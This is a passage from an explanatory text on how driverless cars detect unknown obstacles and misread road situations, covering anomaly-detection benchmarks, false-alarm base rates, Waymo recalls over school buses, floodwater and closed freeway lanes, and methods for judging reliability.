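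Another approach is to name what is normal. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, to find everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and gives those areas the lowest possible suspicion score. In one test on small road hazards, this raised average precision from 77.2 to 81.3. However, finding 95% of the hazard pixels now meant wrongly flagging 11.0% of normal pixels, up from 6.7%. A likely reason is that the outline of "road" sometimes includes a small object lying on it, so an object that should be detected gets the lowest score.

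### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection scores each pixel or lidar point by how much it differs from the training data. The oldest method uses the network's confidence. The network calculates a raw score for every class, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the highest probability is low, the software treats the object as unknown.

The trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Here is an invented example with three classes:

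| Object | Car score | Truck score | Road score | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 12 | 5 | 3 | 99.9% | −12 |
| Armchair | 5 | −2 | −4 | 99.9% | −5 |

The armchair scores low for every class but highest for "car". Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives the same confidence as for a real car. Energy also depends on how high the scores are. It is −ln(Σ e^score), summed over all classes, and a high value means that no class fits well. A threshold of −8 would flag the armchair and pass the car.

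The energy score fails if the network gives an unfamiliar object a high raw score. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that a lidar network confidently labelled as a kind of vehicle. One remedy is to train the network on artificial unknown objects. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raise irregular patches of road surface in real lidar scans and train the network to flag the resulting lumps. They also give the network a second set of outputs for unknown objects, and adjust the energy score to account for some classes being far more common than others.

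The lumps were essential. The network's average precision on the STU validation set was 74.2 with the full method, but only 2.1 when its only examples of unknowns were unlabelled objects in ordinary recordings, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. A lump of asphalt looks nothing like a chair, so in this case training does carry over to new kinds of object.

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. If their outputs differ for an object, it is probably unfamiliar. The method is easy to build but multiplies the computation needed, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that the networks often make the same mistakes. In tests by Nekrasov and colleagues, an ensemble of three did best among five basic methods, but its average precision was only 5.2.

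Mask-based methods use a network that proposes whole regions, each with a class, instead of labelling every pixel separately. They treat pixels outside every region as possible unknown obstacles. Delić and colleagues report that one such method, RbA ("rejected by all"), reached an average precision of 95.1 on one test of road obstacles in photographs. When Nekrasov and colleagues adapted it to lidar, it scored only 0.8, apparently because the lidar network had learned to assign almost every point to some region. A good result with one sensor is therefore weak evidence that a method will work with another.

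The SAFe method instead learns how the image features of each known class are distributed. It gives a high score to areas with improbable features. SAM 3 then averages the scores over whole objects, so that one noisy spot doesn't raise an alarm by itself.

### Results on the benchmarks

The standard tests measure average precision over pixels or lidar points and the false-positive rate at 95% recall. This false-positive rate is the share of normal pixels or points that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unknown ones. The table lists strong recent results.

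| Benchmark | Material | Average precision | Wrongly flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 photos, objects on the road | 95.5 | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 photos, objects anywhere | 96.3 | 2.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | staged road hazards | 93.1 | 0.06% |
| STU, test set | lidar, 51 drives | 61.3 | 3.3% |

*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, covers objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, and animals and unknown vehicles anywhere in the scene. Its test labels are private so that developers can't tune their methods to them. SAFe's result on the obstacles looks nearly perfect, but it takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 65 mph travels 224 metres.

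The pixel scores also make the methods look better than they are, because one large object can contribute more pixels than dozens of small ones. Delić and colleagues report a stricter test on the same kind of obstacle photos, which requires a method to outline each object separately. SAFe had the best average precision in their comparison, at 41.7. When trained on street scenes from another dataset, it scored only 28.7 on video frames and 32.1 on still images in ISSU, a larger benchmark with objects anywhere in the scene.

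Fishyscapes has one part that pastes objects into street photos and another, Lost & Found, that uses real hazards (Blum, 2019). The Lost & Found result in the table is from *OoDDINO* (2025), which lists an average precision of 40.3 for plain softmax confidence. Softmax confidence also did poorly on SegmentMeIfYouCan, with an F1 score below 15 out of 100 on the anomaly photos, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026).

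CODA tests whether detectors can put boxes around unusual objects in recordings from existing driving datasets. Its original version has 1,500 scenes with about 5,900 such objects. When it came out in 2022, standard detectors reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) point out in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* that some of CODA's objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a detector can find kinds of objects it wasn't trained on.

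STU is the hardest of these tests, and its sensors are the most like a robotaxi's. Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past buckets, chairs, surfboards and a computer monitor. Most of the objects are less than a metre high. Li and colleagues raised the best result on the test set from 5.2 to 61.3.

The method is still far from usable as a car's only protection. When scored by objects instead of points, it found 26% of them with a reasonably accurate outline, and its scores imply that about 60% of the objects it reported were false or badly outlined. A few correctly flagged points may be enough to make a car slow down, so the 26% somewhat understates the method's value. But the test excludes everything beyond 50 metres and every object with fewer than five lidar points, and therefore most of what a car on a freeway would need to find in time.

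### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The benchmarks contain far more unknown objects than ordinary roads do, which hides the worst problem, that nearly all alarms on ordinary roads could be false. Suppose one frame in a million contains a dangerous unknown object, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other frames. Over a million frames it raises, on average, 0.99 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At ten frames per second, the car would average one frame with a dangerous unknown object every 28 hours and one false alarm every 100 seconds. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one frame in a million.

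The same imbalance exists within a single lidar scan. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) counted 193.9 million points in STU's 1,960 validation scans, of which 87,499 belonged to unknown objects, or about 45 out of 99,000 per scan. At 95% recall, the method of Li and colleagues wrongly flags 1.43% of the normal points in these scans. In an average scan, it would therefore flag about 1,400 normal points to find 42 of the 45 that belong to unknown objects.

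Tracking helps because a real object is still there in the next frame. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) gives this as the reason to search for obstacles in video instead of single images. Suppose a detector raises false alarms in 1,000 of every million frames, and the car reacts only to alarms in three frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would cut them to one per billion frames. But false alarms tend to repeat, just as misses do. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating each time, 250 per million frames remain, and if the chance is 90%, 810 remain.

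A second sensor removes many of the false alarms that persist. A shadow or a painted sign may fool a camera for several seconds, but lidar measures a flat surface there. Assume that lidar confirms 99% of real objects and 1% of the camera's false alarms:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms per million frames | False alarms per million frames | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
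| One camera frame | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Three frames in a row, 50% chance of repeating | 0.97 | 250 | 0.4% |
| One frame, confirmed by lidar | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| Three frames in a row, confirmed by lidar | 0.96 | 2.5 | 28% |

With the losses from the earlier braking example, braking is the better choice once the chance of a real hazard exceeds 4.8%, so an alarm under either of the last two rules would justify braking. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 6 metres. Requiring lidar confirmation makes the car ignore anything lidar misses, such as a thin chain at a distance. Some things also cause false alarms in both sensors, such as steam from a manhole, which is visible to a camera and reflects laser pulses. For weaker alarms, the car can ease off the accelerator while it collects more measurements, which incurs a much smaller loss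 than braking hard.

Measurements of how much a second sensor helps are less encouraging than this example. Zhang and colleagues added images from eight cameras to LIDO, the lidar method of Mosco and colleagues. At 95% recall, the number of wrongly flagged points on the STU validation set fell from 67.5 million to 20.6 million. But most of that reduction came from retraining the lidar network, which alone brought the number down to 24.9 million. When the researchers replaced the images with fixed values unrelated to the scene, the false-positive rate rose only from 10.6% to 10.7%. Average precision did improve, from 33.5 to 35.7. But the lidar-only method of Li and colleagues scores 74.2 on the same set, so better training with one sensor has gained more so far than adding another.

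### A utility pole, gates and chains

A car can detect an obstacle and still hit it. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley struck a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
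2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The second condition means that the software had detected the pole, since it can't score an object it hasn't found. Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such a score is useful because a car shouldn't brake hard for a plastic bag. But if the score is too low, the car can hit an object it has detected. Suppose the software is 99% sure that something is in the way, and that needless braking again counts as a loss of 5. If it rates the damage at 100, driving on has an expected loss of 99, so the car stops. If it rates the damage at 1, the expected loss is 0.99, so the car drives into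 the pole.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how this score got through reviews, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the error. If so, ordinary trips through such alleys would not have revealed the error, as in Tempe. Waymo updated the software and map in all 672 affected vehicles within 16 days of the crash. The new map includes the missing road edges, so a car should now avoid the pole even if the score is wrong again.

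A safer default is to treat an unidentified object as solid until there is strong evidence that it isn't. The software could lower the damage score if the object drifts in the wind, for example, or if the car ahead drives through it unharmed. This default causes more needless stops for bags and steam.

Waymo took much longer to deal with gates and chains. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and describes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation in May 2024. The main software update followed in November and reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which implies that some could still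 happen.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, but doesn't say how many had each cause. If the occupancy map showed free road where the barrier was, the car needs denser measurements or finer cells, but if the map showed the barrier and the car drove on, more lidar points wouldn't have helped. Engineers can tell which happened by comparing when the map first marked the barrier's cells as filled with when the planner first slowed the car because of them.

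## Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses: failures of interpretation

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and on surface streets they crash less often than human drivers. But between September 2025 and November 2026 they passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes and tried to get around a police roadblock. These sensors can detect buses, police cars and rows of cones without much difficulty, so the question, as with the gates and chains, is what the software did with the measurements.

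### Seeing, interpreting and choosing

A car that drives into a coned-off lane can go wrong at three points, and each one needs a different repair.

| Error | What the car's logs would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | no boxes where the cones stood | better sensors, or more training data for the detector |
| Not interpreting | boxes for the cones, but the lane still marked as open | software that works out what a row of cones means |
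| Choosing wrongly | the lane marked as closed, and a path into it anyway | different priorities in the planner |

The second and third errors can look identical from outside, because a planner weighs probabilities against losses. Suppose a truck ahead is swerving, and staying behind it counts as a loss of 3. One car assigns a 2% probability to the next lane being closed and a loss of 100 to entering a closed lane, so moving over has an expected loss of 2. Another car assigns a 95% probability to the lane being closed, but its designers set the loss for entering a closed lane at only 2, so its expected loss is 1.9. Both cars move over, but the first needs better interpretation and the second needs a better planner.

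### Floodwater in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, so it is apparently the one that Texas Public Radio dated to May.

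This is the clearest case because the car detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep, but wrongly kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. It doesn't explain why the software didn't stop the car. One possible reason is that stopping in a 40 mph lane risks a collision from behind.

Slowing down makes sense if the car uses the extra seconds to find out more, but cameras, lidar and radar can't measure the depth of muddy water. The car can instead estimate the depth from a detailed map of road elevations. Standing water is level, so if the water's edge is 60 centimetres higher than the lowest point of the road, the water there is 60 centimetres deep. This calculation is less reliable in flowing water, which can also carry the car away.

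### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, and wait until the driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In the fall of 2025, Waymos stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explains the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known problems until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

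This can happen without anyone changing the feature itself. Suppose the car makes way whenever it estimates more than a 30% chance that a bus will pull out. The old prediction method gives a waiting bus a 5% chance and the new one gives it 40%, so the car starts making way for it. The new method might be more accurate on average, and engineers who tested only its predictions would have approved it.

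By this account, the car detected the bus and determined that it had to stop, but a wrong prediction then triggered a rule that should never have overridden the requirement to wait. An error in interpretation therefore led to a wrong decision. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, 2025, and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district counted 19 that school year, including one on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one of the 19, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after November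 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If the fleet had 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the total isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Traffic citations are a poor substitute, since a car gets one only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

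The later incidents may also have other causes. The November 2025 fix mainly concerned cars that stop and then leave too early, but a car can also fail to stop at all. In the incident that led to the first federal inquiry, the Waymo came from a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it, according to a letter from NHTSA. A school bus has its stop arm on the left, so the bus may have hidden the arm from the car. It isn't public whether the car detected the flashing lights.

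A car also needs to recognise when its surroundings, such as a school, call for extra caution. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica after she climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the robotaxi was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that her injuries were minor. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs almost 10 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 4 metres from 10 mph. A driver who expects children to step out from between waiting cars would go slower than the sign allows. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough.

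### Work zones on the freeway

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned freeway work zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes, but on May 18 seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

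NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean that the detector missed them or that the software read them but didn't connect them with the ramp. For the Bay Area, the report says that the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. These cars may therefore have interpreted the cones wrongly, chosen wrongly or done both.

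Cones are difficult because they close a lane without blocking it. Federal guidance allows cones along a closed lane on a 65 mph road to be up to 130 feet (about 40 metres) apart. A car 5 metres long fits between them, and an occupancy map correctly shows the gap as free. The closure is only a convention, so software has to join separate cones into a line, extend that line past the next gap and work out which side is closed. From an adjacent lane, the cones look much the same whichever side is closed. Better clues are farther away, such as an arrow board, a row of work trucks or the point where the first cones cut across the lane.

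The map and the painted lines still show the closed lane as open. The lane is also empty, so a planner designed to keep the car away from other vehicles is more likely to choose it. Once inside, the car has clear road ahead and little to make it slow down. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

The June update improved recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also began using information about planned closures. It resumed freeway driving on June 25.

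From October 1 to November 6, Waymos had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On November 6, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked with cones. The new recall, 26E086, covers all 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It attributes the incidents to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again includes failures of both interpretation and choice. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

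The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" for workers and vehicles in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It cited three cars that had entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The department stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the May incidents.

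### A police roadblock that moves

The ban also cited an incident on November 6, in which a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass while others clear debris or a crash ahead. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, slowed down and stayed behind when encountering one.

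When a patrol car weaves across a freeway, a person soon understands that the officer is closing gaps on purpose. Software that predicts each vehicle separately may predict that the car will finish a lane change and leave a gap. If the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, a lane 3.7 metres wide will seem to open up within four seconds. The gap then closes when the car turns back, and another appears on the other side.

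It isn't public whether the Waymo had recognised the vehicles as police cars with their lights on. If it hadn't, the error was in recognition; if it had, the software either failed to interpret the manoeuvre or interpreted it correctly but gave too much weight to making progress. The June update had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. A traffic break can happen on a freeway with no cones, so that improvement may never have been active.

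### The officer behind the traffic

The crash on May 8, 2026 led to recall 26E087. The sequence, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand summary of the filing, was as follows:

1. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection.
2. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped.
3. Cross traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
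4. The intersection looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward.
5. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, since it stopped. Traffic then hid the officer, as it would have from any driver. The failure was that the car stopped following the signal once the officer was out of view. A human driver would assume that an officer who held up a hand three seconds ago still wants the car to wait. The officer may also have been able to see the other vehicle when the Waymo couldn't detect it, which is a good reason to trust the signal over an apparently clear road.

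Ordinary tracking software tends to lose information in this way. A typical tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame and looks for a detection box there. If it finds none for a set number of frames, it deletes the object. Without this rule, false detections of pedestrians would stay in the tracker indefinitely. But suppose the limit is ten frames, or one second, and a 12-metre bus crosses in front of the officer at 5 metres per second. The bus hides the officer for 2.4 seconds, so the tracker deletes the officer's track. When the bus has passed, it starts a new track with no record of the officer's earlier signal.

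A better tracker would ask whether it could have seen the object. Suppose it is 99% sure that an officer is standing at a certain spot, and its detector misses a visible person in 10% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that the officer is still there changes as follows:

| Frames in a row without a detection | Spot in plain view | Spot hidden by a bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
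| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 9% | 99% |

When a bus blocks the view, failing to detect the officer is not evidence that the officer has left. The software can use the occupancy map to check which cells lie behind the bus. The officer may walk a few steps while hidden, so the software should widen the area where it expects to find them again.

Waymo's software could already keep track of a car hidden behind a truck, as in the company's freeway example, but remembering the officer in the same way is not enough. The officer's instruction needs its own entry in memory, recording who gave it, what it was, which lane it applied to, when it began and what would end it. The instruction should hold through a gap in the traffic, until the same officer waves or a colleague who has taken over gives a signal.

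The car also can't wait forever, because the officer might leave while hidden. If such stops last 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that one is still in force is 90% after 3 seconds and 14% after a minute. Waiting is clearly right during a short interruption, but after a long one the car could look for other evidence, such as whether the drivers beside it have started to move, or ask a person for help.

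Public accounts don't establish whether Waymo's software lost track of the officer, lost the instruction, or kept both but gave them too little weight. Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September, according to AutoSpies. It finished on November 6, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Why a patch can miss the next variant

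In most of these cases, two sensible rules conflicted. A car should avoid a swerving truck, but it should also stay out of closed lanes. It should clear the way for a bus, but wait while the bus is loading children. A green light permits a car to go, but an officer's raised hand overrides it. With ten such rules, there are 45 pairs that can conflict and 120 groups of three.

Some of the repairs rank one demand above another. After the school-bus fix, waiting for a loading bus takes priority over clearing the way. After the June update, work zones get more weight relative to other freeway hazards. These rankings don't settle conflicts between other demands. A fixed ranking can also make a car too cautious. An officer may wave traffic into a coned-off lane to get it past a crash, and a car that never enters closed lanes would then block everyone behind it.

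The freeway incidents fit this pattern. Waymo responded to missed ramp signs in April, but in May its cars drove between cones. It updated the software in June, and more cars entered closed lanes in October and November. But the fleet also grew, and Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly. Eleven failures in 1,000 closures would be alarming, but human drivers might do no better than eleven in a million.

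Engineers can check for this before a release by holding out some variants, as they could with rare objects. After a fix for cones, they could test barrels, a police car parked across the lane and a closure where a truck has knocked over the first cones. The school-bus fault calls for rerunning every earlier scenario after each change to prediction, even if the planner stays the same.

### Models that connect images, language and driving

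Developers can use a model trained on text and pictures of the world instead of writing more rules. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, such as the route instruction, and produces a driving path. Many also output their reasoning as text. In principle, a model trained on descriptions of road works and police officers needs no separate rule for a hand-painted "ramp closed" sign.

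Waymo's research model EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is built on Google's Gemini and represents nearly everything as text, including the coordinates of the path. Reasoning in words before planning improved its paths by 6.7%. But EMMA used only cameras, needed a lot of computing power and could process only a few frames at a time. An officer's gesture from ten seconds ago may therefore no longer be in the input, so such a model could interpret a raised hand correctly and still make the mistake of May 8.

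Waymo described a later design, its foundation model, in December 2025. A fast part combines cameras, lidar and radar, while a slower vision-language model handles scenes that need more understanding. Waymo's example is a burning car with free road beside it, where the language model can suggest another route. A separate layer checks the resulting path. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 came after this description, so including a language model evidently wasn't enough to prevent them. It isn't clear from the recall filings what part, if any, the language model played.

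Nvidia's Alpamayo models are trained on driving decisions paired with short explanations of what caused them, such as slowing because a cyclist is moving left. Nvidia (2025) reported that the first version, Alpamayo-R1, planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a model that produced only a path. It took 99 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a moving car. Alpamayo 1.5 scored highest in the comparison on rare scenes described earlier, though its score was low.

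A model's stated reason may not match its path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* compares the two. A model may write that the right lane is closed and still steer into it, much like a planner that fails to act on a correct detection. Nvidia used further training to reward agreement between the explanation and the path. Engineers can test for this agreement by changing one fact, such as moving the cones from the right lane to the left, and checking that both the explanation and the path change.

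### Answers without an image

A language model can also describe a scene correctly without using the image. DriveBench (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. It tests 12 models in 17 settings: one with clean images, 15 with images degraded in different ways, such as by fog, darkness or lost frames, and one with no image.

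Many models gave plausible answers without an image, and their scores often fell surprisingly little. They apparently relied on general knowledge and hints in the questions. If the answer to 90 out of 100 questions about other vehicles is "going ahead", a model that always gives this answer scores 90% without seeing anything. Xie and colleagues found that driving datasets are unbalanced in this way, and that common scoring methods reward fluent answers that contain little information. The models could often recognise that an image was damaged if the question mentioned the damage, but they seldom mentioned it unprompted.

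This kind of guessing is especially risky for closed lanes. Almost every freeway lane is open, so a model that always assumes the lane is open is nearly always right, but it fails when cones close the lane. A useful measure is the difference between a model's scores with and without the image. If a model scores 60 with the image and 55 without it, the image adds only 5 points. Paired images of the same road with and without cones would be a stricter test, because "open" is the wrong answer for half of them.

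DriveBench tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But GPT-5.2, a newer model, still did far worse than people in the gaze test described earlier. A car needs a similar skill to tell whether an officer is signalling to it or to the next lane.

### Asking a person

When a driverless car is uncertain how to proceed, it can send its camera images and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself. This works on a blocked street, where the car can stop and wait. But at 65 mph, a car travels 290 metres during a ten-second exchange, so it needs a safe way to slow down before the answer arrives. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one also won't detect a problem, so it won't request help.

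Remote agents can be wrong too. In January 2026, according to Head Topics, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Other drivers were also passing the bus, which may have contributed to the mistake.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymos stalled at intersections. Head Topics reports that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests jumped and the answers came late.

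A backlog of questions can build up quickly. Suppose 800 cars each send one question an hour, and 20 assistants can each answer one a minute. The assistants can handle 1,200 questions an hour, so cars normally wait very little. If the power cut raises the rate to six questions per car, 4,800 arrive every hour. After ten minutes, 600 questions are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach an assistant. Each waiting car blocks a lane and creates new problems for the cars behind it.

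This is a common-cause failure because the cars all depend on the same limited human attention. Remote help works well for rare problems that affect one car at a time. When a power cut, flood or large event affects hundreds of cars at once, the cars need to handle the usual case alone, and the assistants need a way to answer the same question for many cars together.

### Driving in fewer places

The quickest remedy is to keep the cars away from situations they can't handle. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. After the California ban, it stopped using freeways in its other cities too. That is its only remedy so far for the closed-lane recall.

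A freeway is easy to exclude because the map shows where it begins. Flooding is harder to exclude because someone has to predict where water will collect, and a storm can be worse than forecast. Planned road works appear in a schedule, but a crash can close a lane without notice. School buses run on ordinary streets in every neighbourhood, so avoiding them completely would mean stopping most of the service when children travel to and from school.

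Exclusions also move risk elsewhere. A trip that avoids the freeway passes through more intersections, where the car may meet more pedestrians, officers and school buses. A fleet that stays off freeways also gets no driverless experience with freeway closures, although Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To end the California ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

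## Judging reliability from tests and crash records

Anyone deciding whether a driverless system is good enough, such as the regulator behind California's freeway ban, has two main kinds of evidence: tests from before a release and crash records from after it. Even 100 flawless rides in the cars reveal very little, because, as Understanding Robots points out, people drive tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes.

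### Errors that change the car's path

Benchmark averages such as mean average precision count every miss alike, whether or not it affects the car's path. A planner-centred metric instead measures how much a detector's errors would change that path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed one in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. It takes four steps:

1. Train a planner on human driving, so that for any set of boxes it gives a probability to each place the car might be over the next few seconds.
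2. Run it on the annotators' boxes and record the probabilities, p.
3. Run it on the detector's boxes for the same moment and record the new probabilities, q.
4. Add up p × ln(p / q) over all the places. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the detector's errors make no difference to the planner.

Here is an invented example with only two options, braking and driving on:

| Detector's error | Chance of braking, true boxes | Chance of braking, detector's boxes | Divergence |
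|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian about to cross | 90% | 5% | 2.38 |
| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | 5% | 90% | 1.99 |
| Misses a parked car across the street | 5% | 4% | 0.001 |

A test that scores a detector by how its errors change the car's driving is only as reliable as the planner. If the planner never learned to slow down for people at the kerb, missing them doesn't lower the detector's score. The test also overlooks misses that happen to be harmless. If the car is already braking for a red light, missing a pedestrian changes nothing, but the same miss at a green light could kill someone. Engineers therefore still need to count misses near the car's path, whatever the planner did.

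### Tests by scenario

Engineers can also test the whole system on one situation at a time. For example, they might simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and vary the walking speed, the distance, the light and two other details. Trying ten values for each of the five gives 100,000 versions to run.

Setting a pass mark requires a reference driver. Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which is a stricter standard than the average person. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

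This is useful evidence about human crashes, but a list of them contains few scenes that people handle easily and machines don't, such as a row of cones across a freeway lane.

Judging reliability also requires weighting test results by how often each type of scene occurs. Suppose a car encounters one type of scene every 1,000 miles and fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters. It encounters another type every 100,000 miles and fails in 1 of 100. The common scene then causes 0.01 failures per million miles, and the rare one causes 0.1.

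### Known and unknown hazards

The Uber car in Tempe killed a pedestrian although no sensor had reported a fault. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards of this kind, where every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. (Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults.) ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples from earlier sections:

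| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a pedestrian at an open crossing | gates and chains, once Waymo had identified them as a weakness |
| Unknown | odd cargo that the car happens to avoid | a pickup towed at an angle, before December 2023 |

Engineers aim to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, they can improve the software or restrict where the car drives, then test whether that worked. They have to search for unknown hazards, for example with long test drives and randomly varied simulations.

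I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate how often unknown hazards will turn up. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of surprises. If test cars met 200 surprises in a million miles, and 60 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 30% of the next surprises will be of a new kind. That rate, about 60 per million miles, is high for a car with no driver. The estimate holds only for the same roads and the same software.

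A hazard can also move from one group to another. Waymo had no known problems with stopping for school buses until the August 2025 release changed the software's predictions.

### How many miles are enough

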